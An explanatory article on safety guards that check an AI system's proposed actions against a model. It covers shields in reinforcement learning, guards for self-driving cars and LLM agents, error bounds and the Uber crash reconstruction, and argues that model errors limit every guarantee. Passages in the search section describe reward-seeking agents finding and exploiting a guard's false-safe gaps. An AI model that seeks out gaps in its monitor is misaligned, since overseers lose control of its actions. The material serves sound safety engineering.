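# Safety guards that check actions against a model: how the model's errors limit the guard

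## What a guard does and why it needs a model

A guard checks each action an AI system proposes before the system carries it out, and can block or replace the action. Engineers fit guards to drones, aircraft and self-driving cars, and more recently to software agents that send email and move money. They do this mostly because a learned controller picks the actions, and nobody can inspect its workings well enough to rule out a dangerous choice. To separate harmful actions from harmless ones, the guard must predict what each would lead to. Its model is whatever it uses to make that prediction, such as a table of probabilities, a set of equations of motion or, in some recent designs, a large neural network. A guard can apply its safety rule correctly and still approve a harmful action if its model wrongly predicts a safe outcome.

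### One action, step by step

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a drone that delivers parcels among buildings in a southwest wind. The guard's map divides the airspace into cells. Suppose the drone is in cell 4A, with buildings to the east (5A) and northeast (5B), and its learned controller, the agent, proposes to fly north. In the guard's model, the drone reaches the free cell 4B with probability *p*, and the wind pushes it into the building at 5B with probability 1 − *p*.

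The guard compares this prediction with its safety rule, which forbids collisions with buildings. A designer can demand zero risk, but in the article's demonstration the drone then took the long way round. The rule therefore often includes a risk threshold. For example, the guard might approve an action only if the predicted probability of a collision within a set number of steps, called the guard's horizon, is at most 3 per cent, assuming that the drone flies as safely as it can after that action.

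In the same demonstration, the wind has a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone. With a horizon of one step, the flight north therefore carries a 5 per cent risk, and the guard blocks it. The guard then needs a fallback, which is the action it takes when it blocks a proposal or finds that its model no longer fits. The only other move in the model from 4A is east, which hits a building with or without the wind. For such cases the article suggests braking, landing or the safest move available. Here the safest move is the blocked flight north, so the designer would do better to choose braking or landing.

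With a horizon of two steps, the guard would have kept the drone out of this corner. A drone flying east from cell 3A has a 95 per cent chance of reaching 4A. From there, it has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a building even if it makes its best move. The product, 4.75 per cent, already exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the wind displaces the drone one time in five, but the model puts the probability at 2 per cent. The guard computes a risk of 2 per cent, finds it under the threshold and approves the flight. One such flight in five hits a wall, even though the guard's code works as designed. A guard gives a false-safe verdict when it approves an action that leads to harm, and raises a false alarm when it blocks an action that would have been safe. A model that overstates the wind will cause many false alarms.

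The F-16 fighter jet carries a guard of the same design, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It continuously predicts the aircraft's flight path and compares it with a terrain profile built from onboard elevation data. As soon as the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works*. The pilot can break off the manoeuvre at any time. In an early count, the U.S. Air Force credited the system with saving four lives. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction for control engineers, uses Auto GCAS as its running example. Control engineers call such a guard a safety filter and design it separately from the main controller. Auto GCAS protects only against terrain in its elevation data, so a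 ridge missing from that data would never trigger a recovery.

Guards for software agents follow the pattern too. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes them as monitors that inspect a proposed action and then block it, rewrite it or escalate it before it executes. Some judge only the action. Others, such as *SafePred* (2026), which protects agents that operate a computer, first predict the action's consequences with a learned predictor, usually called a "world model" in AI research. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the strict version of this procedure. The world model receives the situation, the candidate action and the safety rules, and returns the predicted risks. A gate then admits the action or sends it back to the agent for revision, and the revised action goes through the same check. The world model here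 is itself a language model, and Zhao and colleagues found that its predictions were not reliable enough, especially over longer horizons.

### Shields, before the agent or after it

The drone's guard is a shield, meaning a guard that engineers compute from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. Shields are used mostly in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A hot-water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear on the valve, the controller must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank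 holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at the highest inflow add 6 litres, which takes a tank at 93 litres to 99, just under the limit.

This model contains no probabilities. It covers every inflow and outflow in the stated ranges, including combinations that may never occur. A model is conservative if its predicted outcomes include everything that can really happen, and possibly more. The guarantee of a shield built on a conservative model holds whatever the environment does, but the shield also raises some false alarms, because it blocks actions that would go wrong only in cases that never arise. The guarantee depends on the ranges being right. If a worn valve let through 3 litres a second, the shield would still permit opening at 93 litres, and the tank could reach 102. A designer who suspected such wear could add a margin, which is extra distance, time or probability (here, litres)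 that the guard requires to allow for error in its model. Refusing to open the valve above 90 litres would be exactly enough to compensate for the worn valve.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of actions that are safe according to the model, and the agent picks one. If it acts after, it checks the chosen action against the model and replaces it with a safe one if necessary.

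A shield placed before the agent needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of safe actions, as several common ones do. A shield placed after the agent is easier to add, and it works even with an agent that has finished learning and is already in service. During training, however, overriding the agent's actions can slow its exploration and obscure the connection between an action and its reward. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce the effect on exploration by letting the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

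If the model wrongly predicts that a harmful action is safe, the guard allows it, whether the guard lists the permitted actions beforehand or checks the agent's choice afterwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this dependence on the model as a drawback of the method and adds that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

### The local model and the domain model

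That remark about vision concerns one part of the model. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised June 2025) distinguish a local model from a domain model, using a self-driving car as their example. The local model is the car's current picture of the road layout and of the positions and states of the vehicles, pedestrians and obstructions on the road. The domain model is the set of rules the guard uses to predict how that situation will change, such as how quickly a car can stop or what other drivers do at a junction. In the drone example, the cell the drone occupies belongs to the local model, and the wind probabilities belong to the domain model.

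Either perception or the domain model can produce a false-safe verdict on its own. Suppose the car's perception system classifies a block of concrete ahead as an empty cardboard box. The guard checks the proposal to drive straight on, correctly predicts that a car can flatten a cardboard box, and approves. Or suppose perception correctly identifies a motorcyclist, but the domain model assumes that motorcyclists give way, and this one does not.

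The two parts are also built differently, which matters to anyone who has to vouch for them. Engineers can write a domain model in advance and check it against physics and traffic records, but the car has to build its local model as it drives. It must infer its state from cameras and lidars (laser range sensors) with the help of machine learning, whereas a conventional control system reads its state more or less directly from sensors.

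### Assuring the code and assuring the model

Calling a component assured means claiming that evidence and argument justify a stated bound on how often it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby use bounds of one failure in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion, and treat one in a trillion as exceptional. If these are failures per hour of continuous operation, the three main bounds correspond to one failure in about six weeks, 114 years and 114,000 years. No one can run the system long enough to demonstrate the one-in-a-billion bound, so the argument for it has to rest largely on an understanding of how the component works.

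An assurance argument needs more than good predictions. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a model may learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions, but an assurance argument needs to establish how safety changes when visibility drops or a sensor degrades. It also needs to state the conditions under which its claims hold, which are the operating domain of a system or its guard.

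In their workshop paper *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that engineers can build the guard itself by traditional methods and assure it to a high level. But the guard "essentially simulates proposed actions against the model and checks their safety", so it depends on the model. For full assurance, engineers must either assure that model or base the guard on another model that they can assure.

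Suppose the guard's code mishandles one harmful proposal in a billion, and the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome for one in a thousand. The guard then misses about one harmful proposal in a thousand, and improving the code would not noticeably reduce that rate.

A false-safe verdict does damage only if the agent proposes something harmful, which a good agent seldom does. But having a good agent helps much less when it shares a local model with the guard than when the two make mistakes independently, because the mistake that leads the agent to propose driving over the "cardboard box" also leads the guard to approve it.

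Bloomfield and Rushby's report sorts guarded systems into two classes. An assuredly guarded system has a guard that is assured together with the model it relies on. A geofence can meet this standard because keeping a drone inside a fixed boundary takes little more than a satellite position and a stored map, and conventional engineering can supply evidence for both. An unassuredly guarded system has a guard that relies on a model that has not been assured, as in a self-driving car whose guard gets its local model from learned perception. The guard's code may be equally good in both classes. An unassured guard still catches the agent's mistakes when its model is right, such as a swerve into a lane that the model correctly shows as occupied, but its builder cannot state a justified bound on how often it will fail.

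### Whether learned parts deserve any credit

Engineers disagree about whether a builder can simply assure the learned perception system itself, and Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives. The dependability perspective, which comes from traditional critical-systems engineering, requires developers to understand almost completely how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Developers cannot understand a neural network this well, because it is trained on examples, its workings are opaque, and tests can cover only a fraction of the situations it will meet. On this view, an assurance argument should take no credit for learned parts and should rely on guards around them.

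From the trustworthiness perspective, developers can assure the learned parts themselves, at least to some degree, by analysing, testing or restricting them, or by training them differently. Formal verification of neural networks offers some support for this view, but Bloomfield and Rushby object that so far it works only for small networks, not for ones as large as perception needs. They regard the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and place themselves near the dependability end. For simple tasks, however, they think the trustworthiness perspective might provide adequate assurance, for example when a learned component only has to tell motorway driving from city traffic.

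A year later, in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby took a stricter position. They urge engineers to pursue the safe use of AI rather than "safe AI", treating learned components as untrusted black boxes and checking them from outside at runtime. But they concede that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may need AI as well.

That concession limits what the dependability perspective can achieve by itself. A guard can do without learned parts where a simple sensor is enough. Automatic emergency braking, for example, needs only a sensor such as radar and a model of how the vehicle moves, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider strong assurance feasible for it within a narrow operating domain such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". But such a guard is crude. It doesn't protect against other hazards, and a false alarm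 can itself cause a rear-end collision. A guard that must tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, or a cardboard box from concrete, needs a much richer local model, and at present only machine learning can build one.

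## Working out what the guarantee depends on

It helps to know exactly what the guard's guarantee requires of such a model before trying to assure it. A short proof shows this for guards whose models list possible outcomes without probabilities.

### A proof for models without probabilities

Consider a system that acts in steps. At each step, the local model lists the states the system might be in. For each state and action, the domain model lists the states that might come next. The designer also chooses a safe set, which is a collection of states that contains no harmful ones. The proof has four premises:

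- The true state is always on the local model's list.
- The state that really follows an action is always on the domain model's list for the true state and that action.
- The guard admits an action only if every predicted outcome lies in the safe set, whichever state on the local model's list is the true one.
- While the system is in the safe set, at least one action passes this check, so the guard always has a fallback.

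Suppose the system is in the safe set. At least one action passes the check, and the guard allows only actions that pass. The check covers the true state, because that state is on the local model's list. So every outcome the domain model predicts for an allowed action from that state is in the safe set. The real outcome is one of those predicted, so the system is still in the safe set at the next step. The same reasoning applies at every step, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there and never reaches a harmful state.

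The proof assumes nothing about the agent, which could be untrained or even trying to cause harm. It also needs to look only one step ahead, because the safe set already accounts for everything that could happen later. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how designers compute the safe set. They start with the set of harmful states and add every state from which the environment can force the system into that set, whatever the agent does. They repeat this until there are no more states to add. The states outside this set form the safe set, called the winning region in game theory. In the drone example, cell 4A is added in the first round, because the wind can turn either available move into a collision.

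Designers compute the safe set from the domain model before the system runs, so an outcome missing from the model makes that set too large. The missing outcome also makes the guard's predictions incomplete during operation.

An engineer can lengthen the local model's list of possible states to be more confident that it includes the true one, but an action must then be safe from every state on the list. Suppose a drone is too close to a wall to stop, and the list includes one state with a gap on the left and another with a gap on the right. Turning either way would cause a crash in one of those states, so the guard rejects both turns. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that computing policies for such partly observed environments is hard or even undecidable, though designers can sometimes compute shields that permit only some of the safe actions.

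### How one missing outcome breaks the proof

The proof fails in a variant of the water tank example. As before, the valve stays open for three one-second steps, and the model assumes that at most 2 litres flow in at each step and that possibly nothing flows out. But a full tank of 100 litres now counts as safe, so the guard approves opening the valve at 94 litres, since 94 + 3 × 2 = 100. In reality, the valve lets in 3 litres a step.

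| Time | Highest level in the safe set | Highest level predicted | Real level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve opens | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| After one step | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| After two steps | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| After three steps | 100 | 100 | 103 |

The tank leaves the safe set after one step, at 97 litres, although it does not overflow until the third. From then on, no action can prevent the overflow, because the valve has to stay open. The guard's arithmetic is right throughout. A bad gauge would also lead to an overflow, even with a sound valve. If the level is 94 litres in the local model but 97 in the tank, three steps at 2 litres each also end at 103.

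An outcome missing from the model does not always lead to harm. At 40 litres, an inflow of 3 litres a step leaves the tank well inside the safe set. The proof still works if every real outcome that the model omits is also in the safe set. A builder looking for dangerous model errors should therefore start near the edge of the safe set, where a small error can change the guard's verdict.

Alshiekh and colleagues built this dependence into their correctness proof. They compute a shield by solving a game between the system and its environment, and they count the system as the winner whenever the environment departs from the model. A violation can therefore occur only after the model has proved wrong. From then on, the shield doesn't have to block anything, and in their construction it allows every action. A builder who wants protection after that point has to add it separately, such as with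 a monitor that triggers the fallback when observations contradict the model.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that a shield's correctness depends on the model being correct, and that if the model wrongly marks a state as unproblematic, the shield will not protect against reaching it. The printed version of November 2025 lists this among its key insights. The guarantees are "always relative to the world model", and a shield cannot prevent harm that arises from a safety-relevant aspect missing from the model. The article's first author, Könighofer (2026), described an accurate world model as the method's central assumption in *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, a lecture to programming-language researchers. Le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) similarly claim a strict guarantee when the safety-relevant dynamics are known, in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement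 Learning*.

### Whether a conservative model is enough

The proof works for any conservative model, so it doesn't require the model to be "correct" or "accurate". One could object that a guard therefore needs only a conservative model, which is much easier to build than an accurate one.

Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a conservative model can have finitely many states even if the environment has infinitely many or engineers know it only approximately. Such a model can also be easier to justify. To argue that no more than 2 litres a second can enter the tank, an engineer needs to know the bore of the pipe and the highest supply pressure, whereas predicting the actual inflow would take far more data.

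But "no more than 2 litres a second" is still a claim about a pipe and a water supply, and it can be false. A conservative model makes no claim about the world only if it allows any action to lead to any state, and a guard with that model would block everything. To make the guard usable, the designer must rule out some outcomes, which means claiming that they cannot happen. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the designers assume that a second drone is trying to hit the first, so their guarantee holds however the second drone behaves, provided that it flies no faster than the model allows and no third drone appears.

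The shield in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) learns a model of the environment and then replaces it with a simpler one that lists possible outcomes. The safety theorem makes two separate assumptions. It assumes that the simpler model covers everything the learned model can do in the relevant region, and that the learned model is close to the real environment with high probability. The first can be proved mathematically, but the second needs evidence from the environment, even if the model is described as conservative.

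Planning for the worst case is sometimes impractical. Sensors and actuators occasionally fail, but a guard designed as if they always fail would have no useful action left to allow. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends using probabilities in such cases, which makes the guarantee probabilistic too.

### How model error adds to risk

With a probabilistic model, the builder needs to know how far the real risk can exceed the predicted risk, which depends on the model's error at each step. This error is usually measured by total variation, the largest difference between the predicted and real probabilities of any event. If the wind displaces a drone 20 per cent of the time and the model predicts 2 per cent, the total variation is 0.18.

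Total variation has to cover any event, because small errors on single outcomes can add up to a large error on a set of them. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 outcomes, and reality spreads it evenly over 1,000 others. The model is wrong by only 0.001 on each outcome, but the total variation is 1, the highest possible value. Some other measures of closeness are too weak for a guard. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) discusses one under which the error in the probability of reaching a state can go to 1 in two steps, however small the permitted difference.

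Let *e* be the largest total variation for any state and action, and let *H* be the number of steps. Then:

real risk ≤ predicted risk + *H* × *e*

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this relationship to justify shields with learned models, and *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves the underlying result by induction. The model and reality start from the same state, so they do not differ at first. Each step can add at most *e* to the difference in the probability of any event along the path. After *H* steps, the difference is therefore at most *H* × *e*, including for the probability that the system has come to harm by then. This assumes that the local model is right. If it gives the wrong starting state with some probability, that probability is added to the bound.

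If the horizon is 20 steps and *e* is 0.001, which would be very good for a model by most standards, the error term is 0.02, or 2 per cent. A guard with a threshold of 3 per cent might then approve actions with a real risk of up to 5 per cent, which a designer may be able to accept. But if the threshold is one in a million, the error term is 20,000 times as large, and the designer can learn almost nothing from the guard's calculation about whether the real risk meets the threshold.

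Justifying a bound of one in a million over 20 steps requires *e* to be no more than one in 20 million, even for an action with a predicted risk of zero. Goodall and Belardinelli's *RECREG* similarly requires a per-step error no larger than the permitted risk divided by the horizon. Several statistical methods can estimate *e*, but confirming a value this small at 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about 60 million trials without a deviation for each state and action.

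The bound describes the worst case, and the real risk may be much lower. The model's errors might lie far from any hazard, or overstate the danger as often as they understate it. Goodall and Belardinelli call small error in every state a strong assumption, and suggest that small error in the safety-relevant states may be enough. Without evidence about where the errors lie, a builder cannot claim a smaller error term. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each step, and the model leaves the failure out. The predicted risk over 20 steps is zero, but the real risk is 1.98 per cent, almost the full 2 per cent that the bound allows. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) reports a tight bound of this kind for a related measure of closeness, covering every property that depends on a finite number of steps.

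### Choosing the horizon and counting the whole mission

A shorter horizon makes the error term smaller, but the guard can then miss harm that lies beyond it. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot that looks two cells ahead. It can avoid a nearby vat of acid but cannot tell that a conveyor belt leads to another vat further on. In *RECREG*, they therefore assume that some finite horizon is long enough to reveal every action whose eventual risk is too high. This is often reasonable: a car that can no longer stop in time will hit the obstacle within seconds, and a submarine that fails to surface will run out of oxygen within a known time. However, the builder has to justify this additional assumption.

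Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 method simulates only a limited number of steps, because errors build up over long simulations. It uses a learned "safety critic" to estimate the risk beyond the last step. The critic is then part of the guard's model, so its estimates need evidence as well.

Limiting the risk of each action does not cap the risk of a whole mission, even if the model is perfect. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which one action is always safe and another carries a 10 per cent risk of harm each time. The designer wants a risk of at most 10 per cent over four steps. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because the agent could choose the safe one from then on. An agent that takes the risky action four times has a 34 per cent chance of harm.

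Goodall and Belardinelli deal with this in *RECREG* by giving each step its own risk budget and keeping the sum of the budgets within the permitted total. In tests in small simulated environments, the approach reached the intended probability of safety in almost all of them. It fell short mainly in the larger ones, where it was harder to estimate probabilities and explore enough of the environment.

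Model error also accumulates over a mission. With an *e* of 0.001, the error term reaches 1 after a thousand steps, or 100 seconds for a guard that checks ten actions a second, and the bound then no longer limits the risk. A builder who promises a risk per hour or per flight should count all the steps in that hour or flight, not just those in the guard's look-ahead, which may cover only a few seconds.

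### Why false-safe verdicts and false alarms need separate figures

*H* × *e* counts errors in both directions equally, but a guard should treat them differently. If the model omits an outcome that can really happen, the guard can give a false-safe verdict. Predicting an outcome that never happens leaves the proof intact and at worst causes a false alarm.

The two errors also have different consequences. A false alarm triggers the system's fallback, and engineers can examine the blocked proposal afterwards. After a false-safe verdict, the system carries out the harmful action, and often nobody learns of the mistake until the damage is done. A single accuracy figure counts both errors alike. If 10 proposals in 10,000 are harmful, a guard that approves everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The share of harmful proposals that the guard approves is a more useful measure of safety.

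A designer cannot always make a probabilistic model safer by exaggerating a hazard. In cell 4A the wind pushes the drone into a building, so overstating the chance of wind leads only to false alarms. But where a building stands straight ahead and the wind would carry the drone past it, overstating that chance makes the flight look safer than it is. To be conservative in both places, the model must cover a range of wind probabilities, and the guard must judge each action by the probability in that range that makes the action most dangerous.

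In the wind demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, agents whose shields allowed a risk of 3 or 5 per cent learned faster and earned more reward than an agent whose shield allowed none. A better algorithm would not necessarily remove this disadvantage of strict shields. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far. To reduce false alarms without approving more unsafe actions, the designer needs to know more about the environment, so that the model can safely exclude more outcomes.

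### How search finds the guard's mistakes

A low rate of false-safe verdicts can still be too high if the agent makes many proposals. Suppose each harmful proposal has a 1 per cent chance of approval, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is about 10 per cent for 10 harmful proposals, 63 per cent for 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 99 per cent for 459. To keep that chance at 1 per cent over 100 harmful proposals, the guard could approve only about one in 10,000.

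Agents can easily make this many attempts. A learning agent may try millions of actions during training. When a guard sends a software agent's action back for revision, each revision is another attempt. When a shield lists the permitted actions in advance, the agent can compare all of them at once, and one wrongly permitted action may be enough.

Treating the attempts as independent is a simplification, because a guard will often give similar proposals the same verdict. A hundred variations on one plan may amount to only a few separate attempts. On the other hand, an agent that seeks reward does not choose at random among the actions the guard approves.

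Imagine 1,000 plans, 900 safe and 100 harmful. The guard approves all the safe plans and, on average, one of the harmful ones. An agent that picks an approved plan at random will carry out a harmful one about once in 900 choices. Now suppose the harmful plans earn more reward than the safe ones, perhaps because they skip a slow precaution, and the agent picks the approved plan with the highest reward. With the same guard and the same error rate, it will carry out a harmful plan whenever at least one is approved, which happens 63 per cent of the time.

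Goodall and Belardinelli describe a related problem during training. If the shield wrongly lets unsafe actions through early on, the agent may get stuck proposing unsafe actions that earn high rewards, which they say has been seen in robotics environments. To counter this, they give every action the shield rejects a value of zero during learning, so that the agent learns to stop proposing it. This works once the shield has learned to recognise the action as unsafe, but if the model stays wrong, the shield keeps approving the action and the agent keeps earning the reward.

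Search also affects which measurements of *e* a builder can rely on. The bound on real risk holds however cleverly the agent searches, because *e* is the largest error for any state and action. But tests usually measure the average error over the situations the testers included. A model with an average error of 0.001 could be exact in 999 situations out of 1,000 and completely wrong in the last. If that situation offers a high reward, the agent has a reason to seek it out.

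## Finding where the model can be wrong: guards in self-driving cars

To find the model's errors before the agent does, a builder can list the assumptions behind the guard's predictions. The list should cover every measurement the guard receives, every constant in its rules and, as far as possible, whatever the rules leave out. For each entry, the builder supposes an error in the dangerous direction, works out what would actually happen and checks whether the guard would still approve the action.

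Self-driving cars are a good place to practise finding where a guard's model can be wrong. One of their guards is based on a short published formula, and investigators have reconstructed two serious crashes to within fractions of a second.

### The following-distance rule

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. RSS turns common-sense principles such as "do not hit someone from behind" into mathematics. It is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, given reasonable assumptions about other drivers. The car can still be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it.

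Each rule has a condition that a guard can check immediately and a "proper response" that the car must carry out if the condition fails. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a guard that lets the ordinary driving system control the car while the condition holds and switches to a simpler controller, which carries out the proper response, when it fails. The condition defines the safe set from the earlier proof, and the proper response is the fallback.

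For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is a minimum gap:

*d* = *v* × *t* + ½ × *a* × *t*² + (*v* + *a* × *t*)² / (2 × *b*) − *u*² / (2 × *c*)

- *d* is the smallest safe gap between the front of the guarded car and the back of the lead car (zero if the formula gives a negative number).
- *v* is the guarded car's speed, and *u* is the lead car's speed.
- *t* is the response time, from the moment the lead car brakes until the guarded car does.
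- *a* is the most the guarded car might accelerate during the response time.
- *b* is the weakest braking the guarded car will achieve after that.
- *c* is the hardest the lead car will brake.

The first two terms give the distance the guarded car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the lead car's stopping distance, which the guarded car can also use to stop.

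Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *c* is 8 m/s². The required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, so the guard approves following at that distance.

Suppose the road is wet and the guarded car can brake at only 3 m/s². The gap should have been 58.8 metres. If the lead car brakes as hard as the model allows, it stops after 25 metres. The guarded car travels 10.25 metres before it starts braking, and is then moving at 21 m/s, 55.1 metres from where the lead car stops. Braking at 3 m/s², it hits the lead car at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). The local model had the correct position and speed for both cars, but the domain model overstated how quickly the guarded car could stop.

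The same calculation works for the other assumptions. In each row below, the guard allows a gap of 40.4 metres and only one assumption is false.

| Assumption | Reality | Gap needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own braking is at least 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 58.8 m | 10.5 m/s |
| Response time is at most 0.5 s | 1 s | 56.5 m | 11.4 m/s |
| Lead car is travelling at 20 m/s | 15 m/s | 51.3 m | 9.4 m/s |
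| Lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Own acceleration is at most 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 43.2 m | 4.7 m/s |

Getting the lead car's speed wrong is a local-model error, and the others are domain-model errors. A table like this helps a builder decide where evidence matters most. In this example, an extra half-second of delay does far more damage than a lead car with unusually good brakes. The builder also has to consider how likely each error is and whether anyone can check for it. Engineers can test their own car's brakes and response time, but not the brakes of every car it will follow.

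Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that traffic could not flow normally if the model used the most cautious value for the lead car's braking. If the model allowed unlimited braking, the guarded car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which in the example means a gap of 65.4 metres. They therefore want regulators to set reasonable values. But if the lead car brakes harder than the model allows, their proof no longer holds and there may be a crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logical foundations, likewise states that nobody can ensure future safety without suitable assumptions about other vehicles. A value set by a regulator can settle what a driver is entitled to assume, and so who is to blame for a crash, but it does not limit how hard the car in front can brake.

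### What the formula leaves out

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the physics behind the rule in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, as part of a project to validate and improve RSS. They found that no single number describes how well a car can brake. Braking depends on the grip between tyres and road, which changes with the surface, the temperature and any water or ice. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes. In a bend, turning uses some of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for stopping. Brakes also weaken when they overheat, get wet or wear out.

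The lead car's braking is just as uncertain. Its owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres, and although most vehicles are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), some on public roads probably can. Braking also depends on the surface under each tyre, which may differ from the average road conditions. A lead car might brake hard in a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

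Some of the assumptions do not appear in the formula as numbers at all. Koopman and colleagues list events that would violate them:

- A boulder falls onto the road and stops the lead car faster than any brakes could.
- Another car cuts in too close.
- The lead car swerves aside and reveals a much slower one.
- The lead car slides backwards down an icy hill.

A builder who only varied the constants would never find these, so it helps to ask separately what else could change the gap between the two cars.

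Koopman and colleagues also found a case the formula gets wrong. The formula compares the two cars' positions after both have stopped, but they may collide before then. Suppose both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the guarded car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at only 4 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the formula gives a negative number, so any gap counts as safe. But during the response time the guarded car gains 0.75 metres on the lead car and ends up 3 m/s faster. It gains another 1.1 metres before its stronger braking brings the speeds level. If the gap is less than 1.9 metres, the cars collide, even though the guarded car's calculated stopping point is behind the lead car's.

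The assumption that the guarded car brakes less hard than the lead car appears in the original proof, but only in passing. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) verifies the rule with a theorem prover and states the assumption as an explicit precondition. Reading a guard's proof for such preconditions is one of the easier ways to add to the list of assumptions.

Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) to show how much the physical conditions matter. The results ranged from 1.4 metres, for a guarded car with excellent brakes behind a car with poor ones, to 727 metres, for a guarded car with almost no grip behind a car with excellent brakes. Always requiring the worst-case gap would be impractical on a dry summer road. They propose dividing the operating domain into many small regions, such as dry, flat road or icy hill, each with its own braking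 limits and its own proof. They call these regions micro-ODDs (ODD stands for "operational design domain").

The car must then work out which region it is in, and Koopman and colleagues accept that it may sometimes get this wrong. If it selects "dry road" on ice, the guard will apply a proof that is valid for a dry road to an icy one. Their scheme therefore moves much of the uncertainty from the domain model to the local model. They suggest ways to reduce this uncertainty, such as testing the brakes occasionally and switching to a cautious region before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

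### The Uber crash: a detected pedestrian with no correct path

The RSS formula takes the gap and the speeds as given, but they come from the car's perception system, which can be wrong even when the sensors have detected the object.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's self-driving test car, a converted Volvo, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (20 m/s), and she was crossing from its left. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system kept detecting her until the crash.

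| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
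| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The software never predicted that she would walk across the road. It predicted a path from an object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on the object's classification. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software might still have predicted a crossing from her observed speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. It never did, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not consider jaywalking pedestrians.

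The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Without those positions it could not tell how she was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history of positions, it predicted that she would move along the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to objects of that class.

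Both parts of the model were therefore wrong. The local model contained the wrong kind of object and repeatedly lost track of its movement. The domain model had no rule for a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Correcting the classification alone would not have been enough, because even when the software classified the object as a bicycle, which was partly right, it predicted that the bicycle would continue along the left lane.

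The errors used up the time available for braking. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and had limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop from 20 m/s, not counting processing delay. The car was still about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, but only about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact.

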